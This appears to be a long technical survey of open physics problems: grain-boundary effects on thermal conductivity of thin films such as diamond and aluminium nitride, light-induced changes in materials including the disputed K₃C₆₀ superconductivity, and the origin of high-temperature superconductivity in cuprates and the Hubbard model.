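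Aluminium nitride loses less of its thermal conductivity when made into a thin film. A large crystal reaches 321 W/m·K, and *High Thermal Conductivity in Back-End-of-Line Compatible AlN Thin Films* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 45 W/m·K for films made at 400°C on each of four different surfaces. In the team's simulation of a small transistor, covering it with 600 nanometres of aluminium nitride lowered the peak temperature from 92°C to 52°C. The real benefit may be smaller, because the team measured only vertical heat flow and assumed that heat flows equally well sideways. The grains in the film they imaged are upright columns 40 to 60 nanometres wide, so heat moving sideways has to cross many more boundaries.

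### A formula for grain size

The conductivity k of an insulating crystal is roughly

k = ⅓ C v Λ

C is the heat capacity of a cubic metre of the material, v is the speed of the phonons and Λ is their mean free path, the average distance they travel between collisions. The factor of one third appears because phonons move in three dimensions and heat flows along only one of them. In diamond, C is about 1.8 million joules per cubic metre per kelvin and v is about 13,000 metres per second, so a conductivity of 2,000 watts per metre per kelvin implies a mean free path of about a quarter of a micrometre.

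In smaller grains, phonons reach a boundary before they collide. *Thermal Properties of Graphene, Carbon Nanotubes and Nanostructured Carbon Materials* (2011) gives the simplest estimate, which replaces the mean free path Λ with the grain size. For diamond grains of 3 to 5 nanometres, this gives a thermal conductivity of 23 to 39 W/m·K, while Liu and colleagues cite measurements of at most about 12 W/m·K. The measured values are lower partly because boundaries also reflect some phonons.

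Physicists describe this obstruction by the boundary's thermal resistance, R. If heat flows through each square metre at a rate q, the temperature drops by qR at the boundary. For a row of identical grains, each of width d, the effective conductivity follows in three steps:

1. The temperature drops by qd/k across the inside of one grain and by qR at one boundary.
2. The total drop over the distance d is q(d/k + R).
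3. Conductivity is the heat flow times the distance, divided by the temperature drop, so k_eff = d / (d/k + R).

Multiplying the top and bottom by k/d gives

k_eff = k / (1 + kR/d)

Badry and Ahmed (2020), in *A new model for the effective thermal conductivity of polycrystalline solids*, trace this version to 2002. A 1998 version used 2kR/d instead of kR/d because it did not account for two grains sharing each boundary.

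For diamond with k = 2,000 and an assumed R of 10⁻⁹ square metre kelvins per watt, kR is 2 micrometres, so each boundary resists heat as much as 2 micrometres of perfect diamond. *Direct Visualization of Thermal Conductivity Suppression Due to Enhanced Phonon Scattering* (Sood, Cheaito and colleagues, 2018) reports that earlier estimates of R for diamond films range from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸, so the table gives results for both ends of that range.

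| Grain size | Conductivity if R = 10⁻⁹ | Conductivity if R = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 micrometres | 1,670 | 670 |
| 1 micrometre | 670 | 95 |
| 100 nanometres | 95 | 10 |

When the grains are small, the predicted conductivity is close to d/R, and the crystal's own conductivity hardly matters. Doubling k to 4,000 would raise the 95 in the table only to 98. A search for crystals that conduct heat well, such as the company's benchmark, can therefore miss what limits heat flow in a real film. If a candidate's conductivity just reached the benchmark's threshold of 20, it would drop to about 17 in a film with 100-nanometre grains, even with the lower R.

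### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses one R for every boundary, but according to Badry and Ahmed, R depends on several factors, including the angle between the two crystals and the strain at the boundary. *Phonon-Mediated Thermal Transport in Nanocrystalline Silicon Using Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Rezgui, Coll Benejam and colleagues, 2026) reports measured values for silicon from 0.3 × 10⁻⁹ for very orderly boundaries to 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ for some with complicated structures.

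It also uses a single grain size, d. Diamond films grow from tiny seeds, and the grains usually widen as the film thickens, so the bottom conducts heat less well than the top. The grains also tend to form columns. No single value of d can give all four conductivities that Liu and colleagues cite for an earlier diamond film, 1 micrometre thick: 210 vertically and 77 sideways when measured from the top, and 89 and 46 from the bottom.

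Some crystals conduct heat better in one direction than in another, so heat flow also depends on how each grain is oriented. *Deep learning and multi-level featurization of graph representations of microstructural data* (2022) tested two simple ways of averaging over such grains on simulated materials. Both gave biased results, because one assumes the same temperature gradient in every grain and the other assumes the same heat flow.

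Impurities and missing atoms lower k inside the grains. In *Experimental Observation of High Intrinsic Thermal Conductivity of AlN* (2019), commercial aluminium nitride crystals conducted heat less well than samples with 10 to 100 times fewer impurities. A film grown at low temperature may have these defects as well as small grains, and a single conductivity measurement cannot separate their effects.

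A boundary also affects the crystal around it, which is a deeper problem for the formula. Sood and colleagues used a laser spot a few micrometres across to map the thermal conductivity of boron-doped diamond with grains about 23 micrometres wide. The conductivity fell from about 1,000 W/m·K in the middle of large grains to about 400 W/m·K at the boundaries, and they could detect the drop up to 10 micrometres from a boundary. Their simulation of the boundary as a thin barrier between two uniform crystals, as in the formula, predicted a drop of only about 5% in the measured value. Their results fit much better if phonons near the boundary travel shorter distances before scattering.

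Phonons can also cross several grains before they scatter, and low-frequency phonons pass through boundaries much more easily than high-frequency ones. As a result, k and R can change with grain size. In simulations of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, *Temperature Dependence of Thermal Conductivity of Polycrystalline Graphene* (2013) found that smaller grains conducted heat less well inside and had more resistant boundaries.

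### Following the phonons

The Boltzmann transport equation deals with many of these effects by keeping track of each kind of phonon separately:

∂e/∂t + v · ∇e = −(e − e₀)/τ

Here e is the energy that one kind of phonon carries at a given place, beyond what it would carry at a uniform background temperature. The left side describes how this energy changes over time t and moves with velocity v. The right side describes how collisions return it to e₀, its normal value at the local temperature, over a typical time τ.

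A computer can solve the equation by following simulated phonons through a map of the grains. Hori and Oki (2026), in *Fluctuation-based evaluation of thermal conductivity using deviational phonon Monte Carlo simulations*, found a way to do this without heating one side of the sample. They release phonons and record how far each one wanders. After a long time t, the conductivity in any direction is

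k = C⟨x²⟩ / 2t

where ⟨x²⟩ is the average squared distance travelled in that direction. One simulation therefore gives both the vertical and the sideways conductivity, which is useful for films with columnar grains.

But the method still takes the boundary's effect as an input. Hori and Oki set the chance that a phonon gets through a boundary at 1/(1 + 5f), where f is its frequency as a fraction of the highest in the crystal. The highest-frequency phonons get through one time in six, and those at a tenth of that frequency get through two times in three. The 5 is realistic for silicon, but they used it for every boundary. They also checked the method against theory rather than measurements of films.

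Molecular dynamics, which simulates individual atoms, can supply the missing number. Rezgui and colleagues simulated two silicon crystals joined at an angle, kept one end at 400 kelvin and the other at 300, and measured the temperature jump at the boundary. With a machine-learned potential, R rose from 0.50 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.66 × 10⁻⁹ as the boundary's roughness increased from 0.1 to 0.3 nanometres. Two older potentials gave only 1.08 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.17 × 10⁻⁹ for the roughest boundary.

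All these values lie within the measured range, but this is a weak test because the range is wide and the team chose the roughness. They also trained the potential on perfect silicon, so it may be unreliable for the disordered atoms at a boundary. The simulated block was only 12 nanometres long, while many heat-carrying phonons in silicon travel hundreds of nanometres between collisions.

Larger simulations are possible for thin materials. *Million-atom heat transport simulations of polycrystalline graphene approaching first-principles accuracy* (2024) needed only desktop graphics processors. But a single diamond grain 100 nanometres across contains about 180 million atoms, and a useful sample would need many grains. The practical approach is to simulate the atoms at individual boundaries and use the results in a Boltzmann calculation for the whole film.

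Surrogate models, which are neural networks trained to reproduce the results of a slower simulation, could then make the calculation fast enough for design. One common type represents each grain as a point in a graph and each boundary between grains as a link. In *Graph Neural Network for Predicting the Effective Properties of Polycrystalline Materials*, Dai (2022) trained one on simulated samples of a battery ceramic and predicted their lithium-ion conductivity to within 1.4%. Another surrogate, in *Graph neural network prediction of temperature-dependent hydrogen diffusion and thermal conductivity tensors* (2026), gives the thermal conductivity of a small block of tungsten in milliseconds instead of hours. The 1.4% error is relative to simulation, and the error for a real film could be much larger.

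### How well do predictions match real films?

The simple formula overestimates the conductivity of silicon with small grains. Rezgui and colleagues cite a conductivity of about 10 for grains of around 100 nanometres, compared with 148 for a single crystal. Even with the highest measured boundary resistance, the formula gives 34. Impurities may explain part of the difference, but the formula is also least reliable when grains are smaller than many of the phonons' free paths, as they are here.

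More detailed models have done better on diamond. *The Heat Conduction Renaissance* (2018) describes a model that accounts for how grains widen during growth and how phonons scatter at their boundaries. In films about 1 micrometre thick, it reproduced the difference between vertical and sideways conductivity and the change in conductivity with depth. The researchers also used the model to estimate R, at 1 to 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the agreement came partly from fitting. A stricter test would use that same value to predict the conductivity of films from another laboratory.

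Researchers often adjust R until the prediction matches measurements. *Critical role of phase-dependent properties in modeling photothermal sintering of LiCoO2 cathodes* (2026), for example, treats each boundary as a thin layer of poorly conducting material. The layer's thickness, 1.8 nanometres, comes from a fit to published measurements of films with 10-nanometre grains.

Unreliable measurements make it harder to test any model. Liu and colleagues report a value of 73 for their 760-nanometre diamond film and compare it with roughly 300 for another laboratory's film of almost the same thickness, also grown at about 400°C. Some of the difference may be real, and some may come from the measurement method. Both laboratories coated their films with metal, heated them with a laser and tracked how they cooled. Liu and colleagues measured from the bottom, where the grains are usually smaller, because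 the top was too rough.

The method becomes unreliable for very thin films because they add so little resistance. A 130-nanometre diamond film with a reported conductivity of 300 would have about a thirtieth of the resistance that Liu and colleagues found at the boundary between the metal coating and their thinner film. A small error in the boundary resistance could therefore completely hide the film's resistance. Guo and colleagues note that some published values for thin aluminium nitride films are higher than theory allows.

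### Designing grains that can grow

Working backwards from a conductivity to a grain structure is harder because many structures have the same conductivity. By the simple formula, a diamond film with a conductivity of 73 could have 76-nanometre grains with R at 10⁻⁹, or 760-nanometre grains with R at 10⁻⁸. In the first case, an engineer would raise the conductivity by enlarging the grains, but in the second, making the boundaries more orderly might work better.

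One conductivity measurement cannot determine a sample's grain structure, but *Distributional Inverse Homogenization* (Vadeboncoeur, Girolami and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can infer the statistics of the grains from the spread of conductivities across many samples. The tests used simulated materials, mostly in two dimensions.

A designer needs only one structure that works, so finding one is a bigger problem than having many possible answers. *Microstructure-Aware Bayesian Materials Design* (2025) reports that calculating the conductivity of one simulated structure took about 250 seconds on 28 processors, so testing 10,000 structures one after another would take about a month. Generative models can shorten the search by proposing structures likely to meet the target. In *Design-GenNO* (2025), 96% of the proposed structures had a simulated conductivity in the desired range,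 compared with 44% for an earlier model. *PolyCrysDiff* (2026) can generate three-dimensional grain structures with a chosen average size and roundness.

Manufacturers can control the grains in a film only indirectly, through the temperature, the gases, the density of the seeds and the growing time, and these choices often conflict. More seeds form a continuous film sooner but leave each grain less room to grow. Growing diamond at a lower temperature protects the chip but tends to leave more defects and other forms of carbon in the film. Larger grains conduct heat better but can leave a rough interface with the silicon, which adds thermal resistance.

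A useful design method would therefore search through growth conditions, predict the grains each would produce and then calculate the heat flow. It would need scarce data that link all three. Liu and colleagues, for instance, have published their films' conductivity and images of similar films, but not yet the detailed growth procedure.

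## How does light change the way a material behaves?

Light can change a material by exciting its electrons, shaking its atoms, or shifting its energy levels while the light is on. Physicists can predict the shifted energy levels fairly well, but they still disagree about the most famous case of shaken atoms, a carbon compound that may briefly superconduct far above its normal temperature limit.

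Schock describes the prize task as explaining why light changes how materials behave, which is too broad to define one problem. Two obvious candidates are the possible superconductor and the "hidden" phases that some materials enter only after a flash of light. Lab Manager's *A New Study Reveals Hidden Phases of Matter*, for example, describes a metal oxide that very fast pulses make ferroelectric, meaning that its positive and negative charges separate. But Felipe da Jornada, the Stanford adviser, works on calculating how excited electrons behave, so the task may be about a general theory rather than a single effect.

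| What the light does | Example | Result | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excites electrons | Vanadium dioxide | An insulator becomes a metal | Until the material cools |
| Shifts energy levels | Bismuth selenide | A gap opens between levels | Only during the pulse |
| Drives vibrations | K₃C₆₀ | Electrical resistance seems to vanish | Up to about 10 nanoseconds |

### Vanadium dioxide: do electrons or atoms move first?

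Vanadium dioxide is an insulator at room temperature and a metal above about 67°C. In the insulator, the vanadium atoms sit in pairs, which trap electrons that would otherwise carry current. Heat breaks up the pairs. A laser pulse can also break them up, before the atoms warm up, by knocking electrons out of the bonds between them.

In 2004 Andrea Cavalleri and colleagues used light pulses as short as 15 femtoseconds. The metal still took about 80 femtoseconds to appear, which is half a cycle of the vibration that would carry the atoms out of their pairs. The team concluded that the atoms have to move before the electrons can flow. In 2017 Marieke Jager and colleagues measured the change with extreme ultraviolet light and got 26 femtoseconds, plus or minus 6. The atoms can't move far in that time, so their result suggests that the electrons change first. The two teams tracked different signals,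 which may account for some of the disagreement.

X-ray measurements in 2018 showed that the pairs broke up in a disorderly way, with the atoms moving in different directions instead of in step. A simulation of one perfectly repeating unit cell would miss this disorder.

### Energy levels that exist only under light

A crystal's repeating pattern in space sorts its electrons into bands of allowed energies. Light adds a pattern that repeats in time, which produces copies of each band, shifted up or down by the energy of one photon, two photons and so on. Physicists call these copies Floquet states. A gap can open where a copy crosses another band, so light can change how a material conducts without exciting many of its electrons.

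In 2013 Nuh Gedik's group at MIT observed these copies on the surface of bismuth selenide, where the filled and empty bands normally meet at a point. The group applied infrared pulses with a photon energy of 0.12 eV, then used a second pulse to knock electrons out and measure their energies. The copies were 0.12 eV apart. When the electric field of the infrared light rotated (circular polarisation), a gap of about 0.05 eV also opened at the meeting point. It stayed closed when the field only swung back and forth. For fairly weak light, theory gives

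gap ≈ 2(evE)² / (ħω³)

Here e is the electron's charge, v its speed near the meeting point, E the strength of the electric field, ω the light's angular frequency and ħ the reduced Planck constant. Halving the frequency makes the gap eight times as large for the same field, which is one reason to use infrared light. Even then, the experiment needs a field of tens of millions of volts per metre, and most materials would overheat under continuous light that strong.

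Da Jornada has worked on a version that may need less light. A pulse of light can create excitons in a semiconductor, each made of an excited electron and the positively charged hole it leaves behind. He and his colleagues, working with a group in Okinawa, found that a high density of excitons in an atomically thin semiconductor changes the material's bands much as strong light would.

### Does K₃C₆₀ superconduct under light?

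K₃C₆₀ is a solid made of football-shaped carbon molecules with potassium atoms between them. It is a metal that superconducts below 20 K. *An optically stimulated superconducting-like phase in K3C60 far above equilibrium Tc* (2015) describes how Cavalleri's group shook the molecules with infrared pulses of 1.1 millijoules per square centimetre. One picosecond after a pulse, a sample at 100 K responded to terahertz light (lower in frequency than infrared) much as it does when superconducting.

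The group then made the state last longer. *Evidence for metastable photo-induced superconductivity in K3C60* (2020) reports that pulses of 300 picoseconds produced a state lasting about 10 nanoseconds, long enough to measure its resistance with electrical contacts. In *Giant resonant enhancement for photo-induced superconductivity in K3C60*, Rowe, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found a much stronger response near 10 terahertz, about a quarter of the original frequency, at temperatures up to room temperature. The molecular vibration the group first set out to drive may therefore not be the important one.

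The terahertz evidence is ambiguous because a very good metal can look like a superconductor. In the simplest model of a metal, the conductivity has two parts:

σ₁ = (ne²/m) γ / (ω² + γ²)

σ₂ = (ne²/m) ω / (ω² + γ²)

The first part, σ₁, describes current that loses energy as heat, and the second, σ₂, describes current that lags behind the field without losing energy. Here n is the number of electrons per cubic metre, m is their mass and γ is the rate at which they scatter. The paired electrons in a superconductor don't scatter, and setting γ to zero makes σ₁ vanish and σ₂ grow as 1/ω towards low frequencies. Cavalleri's group reported both signs. But a metal also comes close to this pattern if γ is much smaller than the frequencies in the experiment.

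Dodge, Lopez and Sahota (2022) argue in *Optical Saturation Produces Spurious Evidence for Photoinduced Superconductivity in K3C60* that the excited material is just such a metal. The infrared pulse reaches only about 220 nanometres into the sample, but the terahertz light used to measure the result goes more than three times as deep, so most of the material measured is unexcited. Cavalleri's group therefore had to calculate the reflectance of a uniformly excited sample. The raw reflectance rose by at most 3.4%, while the calculated reflectance rose by up to 15%.

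That calculation assumed that the change in conductivity fades exponentially with depth, however strong the pulse. Dodge and colleagues think that the change levels off, or saturates, near the surface. If f is the pulse energy divided by the energy at which saturation sets in, and Λ is the depth the pulse reaches, the correction works as follows:

1. The change at the surface is Δσ f/(1 + f), where Δσ is the largest possible change.
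2. Adding up the change at all depths gives Δσ Λ ln(1 + f), which is roughly what the terahertz light measures.
3. The original analysis divides this total by Λ, so it puts the surface change at Δσ ln(1 + f).
4. It therefore overestimates the surface change by a factor of (1 + f) ln(1 + f) / f.

The fit gives a saturation value of 1.0 ± 0.5 millijoules per square centimetre. For a pulse of 3 millijoules per square centimetre, f is 3 and the overestimate is a factor of 1.85 (about 1.6 to 2.3 within the error range). After the correction, σ₁ stays well above zero, and the result resembles that of an ordinary metal whose electrons scatter about a third as often as usual.

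Saturation doesn't rule out superconductivity, though. *Ultrafast dynamics and light-induced superconductivity from first principles* (2026) predicts that, in a K₃C₆₀ sample initially at 30 K, the superconducting gap stops growing at about 5 millijoules per square centimetre. The critique shows that the terahertz data also fit a metal, so other evidence is needed to distinguish the two.

Cavalleri's group replied in October 2026 with measurements on YBCO, a cuprate that shows a similar effect. Kaj, Martens and colleagues (2026), in *Unambiguous determination of the THz conductivity in driven YBa2Cu3O6+x*, found that a strong pulse makes YBCO reflect more of the pulse and absorb the rest in a thinner layer. Both changes can look like saturation. After accounting for them, the superconducting part of the signal was still 81% or 92% of the original estimate, depending on the pulse frequency.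 This answers the criticism well for YBCO, but Kaj and colleagues warn that the same correction could raise or lower the estimate in other materials. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent measurement for K₃C₆₀.

Magnetism could provide a more decisive test, because a superconductor pushes out a magnetic field and a very good metal does not. Cavalleri's group has reported this expulsion in YBCO. De Vecchi, Buzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Search for Magnetic Field Expulsion in Optically Driven K3C60*, looked for it in a pellet of K₃C₆₀ at 50 K, in a field of 0.5 millitesla. They saw no change larger than about 50 nanotesla, and simulated what they should have seen in three cases:

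| If the excited material pushes out the field | Expected change (nanotesla) |
|---|---|
| As strongly as the ordinary superconductor at 4 K, and keeps doing so | −115 |
| As strongly as the ordinary superconductor at 16 K, and keeps doing so | −40 |
| As strongly as at 4 K, but only during the pulse | −2 |

The experiment therefore makes the first case unlikely but could not have detected the other two. De Vecchi and colleagues expected the second, because in earlier measurements on a thin film, the excited material carried current much as the ordinary superconductor does near 16 K. Those electrical measurements are the best evidence for superconductivity, since they don't rely on the disputed depth calculation. The pulse can also excite a thin enough film all the way through, and Dodge and colleagues recommend using such films for the optical measurements.

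The light makes K₃C₆₀ a much better conductor, but nobody has shown conclusively that it becomes a superconductor. *Pressure tuning of light-induced superconductivity in K3C60* (2017) reports that the excited material turns into a highly conducting metal when squeezed, so it may be a superconductor under some conditions and a metal under others.

### Why the theory is difficult

Materials scientists mostly calculate the state with the lowest energy, or the most stable state at a given temperature. A laser pulse drives a material out of both. For a short time, the electrons may be thousands of degrees hotter than the atoms, so the material has no single temperature. Its next state depends on the states it passed through as well as on how much energy it absorbed.

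Electrons, atoms and heat also move on very different time scales. Electrons can respond in less than a femtosecond, atoms typically take a hundred femtoseconds or more to complete a vibration, and heat may take nanoseconds to escape. A simulation needs steps short enough to follow the electrons and has to run long enough to capture the atoms' motion. At one attosecond (a thousandth of a femtosecond) per step, following the K₃C₆₀ state for 10 nanoseconds would take ten billion steps.

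Ordinary DFT can't fill the gap, because the proof behind it covers only states of lowest energy.

### Three ways to calculate an excited material

**Time-dependent DFT** extends the method to moving electrons. Erich Runge and Eberhard Gross proved in 1984 that, for a given starting state, the changing electron density still determines everything else. The computer follows each imaginary electron's wavefunction ψ through time:

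iħ ∂ψ/∂t = [−(ħ²/2m)∇² + v(r, t)] ψ

The potential v has the same parts as in ordinary DFT, plus the laser's field. The calculation gives the absorbed energy, the currents and the forces on the atoms. In the exact theory, the exchange-correlation part depends on the density at all earlier times. Nearly all practical calculations use only the density at the present moment, so the simulated electrons don't scatter and relax realistically. With the simpler functionals, the method also fails to produce excitons in solids.

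**GW and the Bethe–Salpeter equation** treat excitons much better. GW gives the energy needed to add or remove an electron while the other electrons adjust. The Bethe–Salpeter equation then adds the attraction between an excited electron and its hole:

(E_c − E_v) A_vc + Σ K_vc,v′c′ A_v′c′ = Ω A_vc

E_c − E_v is the energy needed to lift an electron from level v to level c. K is the interaction between two electron–hole pairs, A is the contribution of each pair to the exciton, and Ω is the exciton's energy. Holzer and Franzke (2025), in *A Guide to Molecular Properties from the Bethe–Salpeter Equation*, call the combination a computationally efficient alternative to time-dependent DFT, partly because it handles excitations that move charge from one place to another.

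Solving the Bethe-Salpeter equation for a crystal can still take a lot of computation. With two filled and two empty levels at each of 10,000 electron momenta, there are 40,000 pairs of filled and empty levels, and 1.6 billion interactions between those pairs. *Efficient Interpolation of the Bethe-Salpeter Hamiltonian at Arbitrary Momenta* (2026) reduces the work by interpolating between momenta. But the standard method assumes a few excitations in an otherwise undisturbed crystal with fixed atoms, so it can predict which colours of light a semiconductor absorbs, but not what the semiconductor will become when hit by a strong pulse.

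**Non-equilibrium Green's functions** can include strong pulses and scattering. They track a quantity G(t, t′) that links an electron's behaviour at two different times, so they keep the memory effects that time-dependent DFT usually leaves out. But doubling the length of a full simulation requires four times the storage and about eight times the computation. Faster versions make further approximations. The usual treatment of interactions works best when they are fairly weak, so it is unreliable for vanadium dioxide or the cuprates.

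Da Jornada, Steven Louie and colleagues used a method of this kind in 2021 to calculate the current that steady light produces in a single layer of germanium sulphide. Excitons greatly increased the current, and produced a current even when the photons had too little energy to free an electron. In 2023 da Jornada and Louie published calculations of how quickly vibrations scatter excitons in a single layer of molybdenum disulphide. Both materials are semiconductors whose electrons are fairly well understood, so extending this work to strongly correlated materials would be a large step.

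AI can make some of these calculations faster. Bowen Hou, Jinyuan Wu and Diana Qiu at Yale trained a neural network to predict GW energy levels in two-dimensional materials from DFT results, with an average error of 0.11 eV. A project at the University of California, Riverside, described by Novus Light, combines machine learning with quantum calculations to design laser pulses and predict how they transfer energy to large, complex materials. However, models of strongly excited materials have few accurate examples to train on.

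### What an explanation would have to predict

Explanations in this field often come after the experiment. Bryan Wong, who leads the Riverside laser project, told UC Riverside (2025), "Usually, we create new materials and then ask theorists to explain their behavior." He was discussing a different project, which starts from predictions.

An experiment has already confirmed one such prediction from Floquet theory. In 2009 Takashi Oka and Hideo Aoki predicted that light with a rotating electric field would open a gap in graphene, whose bands also meet at a point. In 2013 Gedik's group saw the same effect in bismuth selenide.

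There is no comparable success for K₃C₆₀. In different theories, light strengthens the attraction between electrons, amplifies the vibrations that bind them into pairs, or creates Floquet states that favour pairing. *Giant Resonant Enhancement of Photoinduced Dynamical Cooper Pairing, far above Tc* (2026) and *Microscopic mechanism for resonant light-enhanced pair correlations in K3C60* (2026) both propose resonant mechanisms, but Rowe and colleagues had already measured the resonance. Agreement with a known result is weak evidence for any one theory when several can explain it.

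A general theory should start from a material's atoms and a description of the light pulse. It should predict which new state will form, how much light that takes, which frequency works best and how long the state will last. It should also identify similar materials in which the same pulse will have no effect. For vanadium dioxide, it would have to predict whether the electrons or the atoms change first. For light-induced superconductivity, the best test would be to predict how strongly a compound that nobody has yet tried will push out a magnetic field.

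## Why do cuprates superconduct at such high temperatures?

Electrons in a cuprate probably pair up mainly because they repel each other, not because of the atomic vibrations that pair them in ordinary superconductors. Physicists still disagree about how repulsion can do this. They also can't use a cuprate's structure to predict the temperature at which it will start to superconduct.

Schock describes the prize task as developing a theory of high-temperature superconductivity in cuprates. That could mean solving the standard mathematical model of these materials, showing that the model describes them correctly, or predicting their transition temperatures. Solving the model might not help predict the transition temperatures.

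### How electrons pair in ordinary superconductors

A superconductor loses its electrical resistance below its transition temperature, Tc. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained how this happens in 1957. Their account, called BCS theory, works as follows:

1. An electron moving through a crystal pulls the nearby positive ions slightly towards it.
2. The ions are heavy and slow, so the electron has moved on by the time they bunch together.
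3. The bunched ions attract a second electron. This links the two electrons as a pair, even though they repel each other.
4. The pairs overlap and share a single quantum state. An obstacle can't scatter one pair without breaking it up, and at low temperatures there is too little energy for that.

The moving ions are a vibration, so physicists say that phonons provide the attraction. In the simplest version of the theory,

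k Tc ≈ 1.13 ħω e^(−1/λ)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, ħω is the energy of the phonons and λ measures how strongly they make electrons attract each other. If ħω corresponds to a temperature of 300 K and λ is 0.3, Tc is about 12 K. Heavier atoms vibrate more slowly, so a heavier isotope of an element should have a lower Tc. Experiments on many metals have confirmed this.

William McMillan published a more realistic formula in 1968, and many physicists came to believe that phonons could not raise Tc much above 40 K. But a high Tc alone doesn't rule out phonons. Lanthanum hydride superconducts at about 250 K under more than a million atmospheres of pressure, apparently through phonons, which can produce such a high Tc because hydrogen atoms are very light and vibrate quickly.

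### Why the cuprates were a surprise

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at about 30 K in an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper. Within a year, another group had reached 93 K in YBCO, an oxide of yttrium, barium and copper. Liquid nitrogen boils at 77 K, so it is a cheap way to keep YBCO superconducting. A mercury-based cuprate reached about 133 K in 1993.

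Electrons in the cuprates form pairs, but the evidence is against the usual cause, vibrations of the crystal lattice. If oxygen vibrations paired the electrons in YBCO in the ordinary way, replacing the oxygen with the heavier isotope oxygen-18 would lower Tc by about 5 K. In samples with the highest Tc, the substitution lowers it by less than 1 K.

The pairs also have an unusual shape. In most superconductors, the wavefunction of a pair has the same sign in every direction. In a cuprate, it is positive along one axis of the copper-oxide layer, negative along the other and zero on the diagonals between them, a pattern called d-wave pairing. Chang Tsuei, John Kirtley and colleagues confirmed it in 1994 with a ring made from three YBCO crystals turned at different angles. Because of the change of sign, the ring trapped half the usual minimum magnetic flux. Phonons usually favour pairs whose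 wavefunction does not change sign.

BCS theory also starts from an ordinary metal, in which electrons move almost independently. The cuprates are nothing like that.

### From magnet to superconductor

Lanthanum copper oxide is an insulator, although simple versions of DFT predict that it is a metal. Repulsion between electrons holds one in place on each copper atom. These electrons act as small magnets, and neighbouring ones point in opposite directions, a pattern called antiferromagnetism.

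Chemists can replace some of the lanthanum with strontium, which has one fewer electron to give. Each strontium atom leaves a hole, or missing electron, in the copper-oxide layers. The number of holes per copper atom, called the doping, determines how the material behaves at low temperature:

| Doping (approximate) | Low-temperature state |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.02 | Antiferromagnetic insulator |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | Poor conductor with disordered magnetism |
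| 0.05 to 0.27 | Superconductor, with the highest Tc (about 38 K) near 0.16 |
| Above 0.27 | Ordinary metal |

The superconducting region forms a dome on a graph of temperature against doping, and the states above it are just as puzzling. The pseudogap lies on the low-doping side. In it, many of the electron states that would normally carry current have disappeared, although the material is not superconducting. Some physicists think that electrons have already paired there but that the pairs' wavefunctions are out of phase with one another. Others think that the pseudogap is a separate kind of order that competes with superconductivity for electrons.

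Near the top of the dome, the material becomes a strange metal when warmed. Its resistance rises in proportion to temperature, often down to very low temperatures, while an ordinary metal's resistance usually levels off on cooling. Electrons seem to scatter about once every ħ/kT, or 76 femtoseconds at 100 K, a rate that may be close to a quantum limit. One proposed cause is a quantum critical point, a phase transition at absolute zero that depends on doping instead of temperature.

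A complete theory would have to explain all these states, and so would have to cover much more than how electrons pair.

### The Hubbard model

Most theorists start from the Hubbard model, which reduces a copper-oxide layer to a square grid with one site for each copper atom. Its total energy is

H = −t Σ⟨ij⟩σ c†ᵢσ cⱼσ − t′ Σ⟨⟨ij⟩⟩σ c†ᵢσ cⱼσ + U Σᵢ nᵢ↑ nᵢ↓

- c†ᵢσ cⱼσ moves an electron with spin σ (up or down) from site j to site i.
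- t sets how easily electrons hop to the four nearest sites.
- t′ does the same for the four diagonal neighbours. The plain model leaves this term out.
- nᵢ↑ and nᵢ↓ count the electrons of each spin on site i, so U is the energy penalty when two electrons share a site.

The model contains no phonons. If it superconducts, repulsion alone can be enough.

The antiferromagnetism follows from t and U. Take two neighbouring sites with one electron each. If the spins point the same way, the quantum rule against identical electrons sharing a state prevents either from hopping across, so the energy stays at zero. If the electrons have opposite spins, one can briefly visit the other's site. The lowest-energy state is then a singlet, an equal mixture of up–down and down–up in which the total spin is zero. Hopping links it to the states with both electrons on one site, with a combined strength of 2t.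 The possible energies E satisfy

E(E − U) = 4t²

E = ½ [U − √(U² + 16t²)] ≈ −4t²/U when U is much larger than t

Opposite spins therefore lower the energy by

J = 4t²/U

For t = 0.4 eV and U = 3.2 eV, this gives J = 4 × 0.16 / 3.2 = 0.20 eV. The exact two-site formula gives 0.19 eV. Neutron and light scattering experiments on lanthanum copper oxide give about 0.13 eV, so the estimate is about 50% too high, which is reasonable for a model that leaves out the oxygen atoms.

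Even the measured value corresponds to about 1,500 K, more than the energy of any phonon in the material. Magnetism is therefore strong enough to produce a high Tc, if it can pair the electrons.

### Does the model superconduct?

The model takes one line to write down but is extremely hard to solve. A grid of 24 by 24 sites with one hole for every eight sites has 504 electrons, which can be arranged in about 10³⁴⁰ ways. Several kinds of order also have almost the same energy, so a small error can make the wrong one appear to have the lowest energy.

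The main competitor to superconductivity is a striped state, in which the holes gather into lines with antiferromagnetic strips between them. Real cuprates have stripes too. In one that contains barium, Tc drops sharply at a doping of one eighth, where the stripes are strongest. Many simulations use this doping because it is a demanding test.

*Absence of superconductivity in the pure two-dimensional Hubbard model* (Qin, Chung and colleagues, 2019) combines two methods. One is very accurate on narrow strips of the grid. The other uses random sampling and can handle wider strips, but it needs an approximation, which the team checked against the first method. They added an artificial field that encourages pairing, measured how strongly the electrons paired, and estimated how much pairing would remain on an infinite grid as the field shrank to zero.

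At U = 8t and a doping of one eighth, the remaining pairing was 0.003 ± 0.006, consistent with zero. As the artificial field weakened, the pairing faded and the stripes grew stronger. The team concluded that the plain model does not superconduct when U is about 6 to 8 times t and the doping is between 0.1 and 0.2, the range most relevant to cuprates. They did not rule out superconductivity outside that range.

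In 2024 Hao Xu and colleagues, including several members of the same team, added diagonal hopping to the model and found superconductivity both when they removed electrons and when they added them. With electrons removed, the superconductivity coexisted with stripes that held fewer holes than those in the plain model.

However, Hong-Chen Jiang, Thomas Devereaux and Steven Kivelson published simulations in 2026 of strips eight sites wide and found no superconductivity when t′ was negative, as it is in cuprates with electrons removed. Their strips had open ends, which tend to favour stripes, so their method may underestimate pairing.

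### Neural networks as wavefunctions

Neural networks have recently provided a separate check. The network takes an arrangement of electrons as its input and gives the wavefunction's value for that arrangement. A computer samples thousands of arrangements, estimates the energy and adjusts the network to lower it. No trial wavefunction can have less energy than the true lowest-energy state, so if two networks are trained on the same problem, the one with the lower energy is usually closer to that state.

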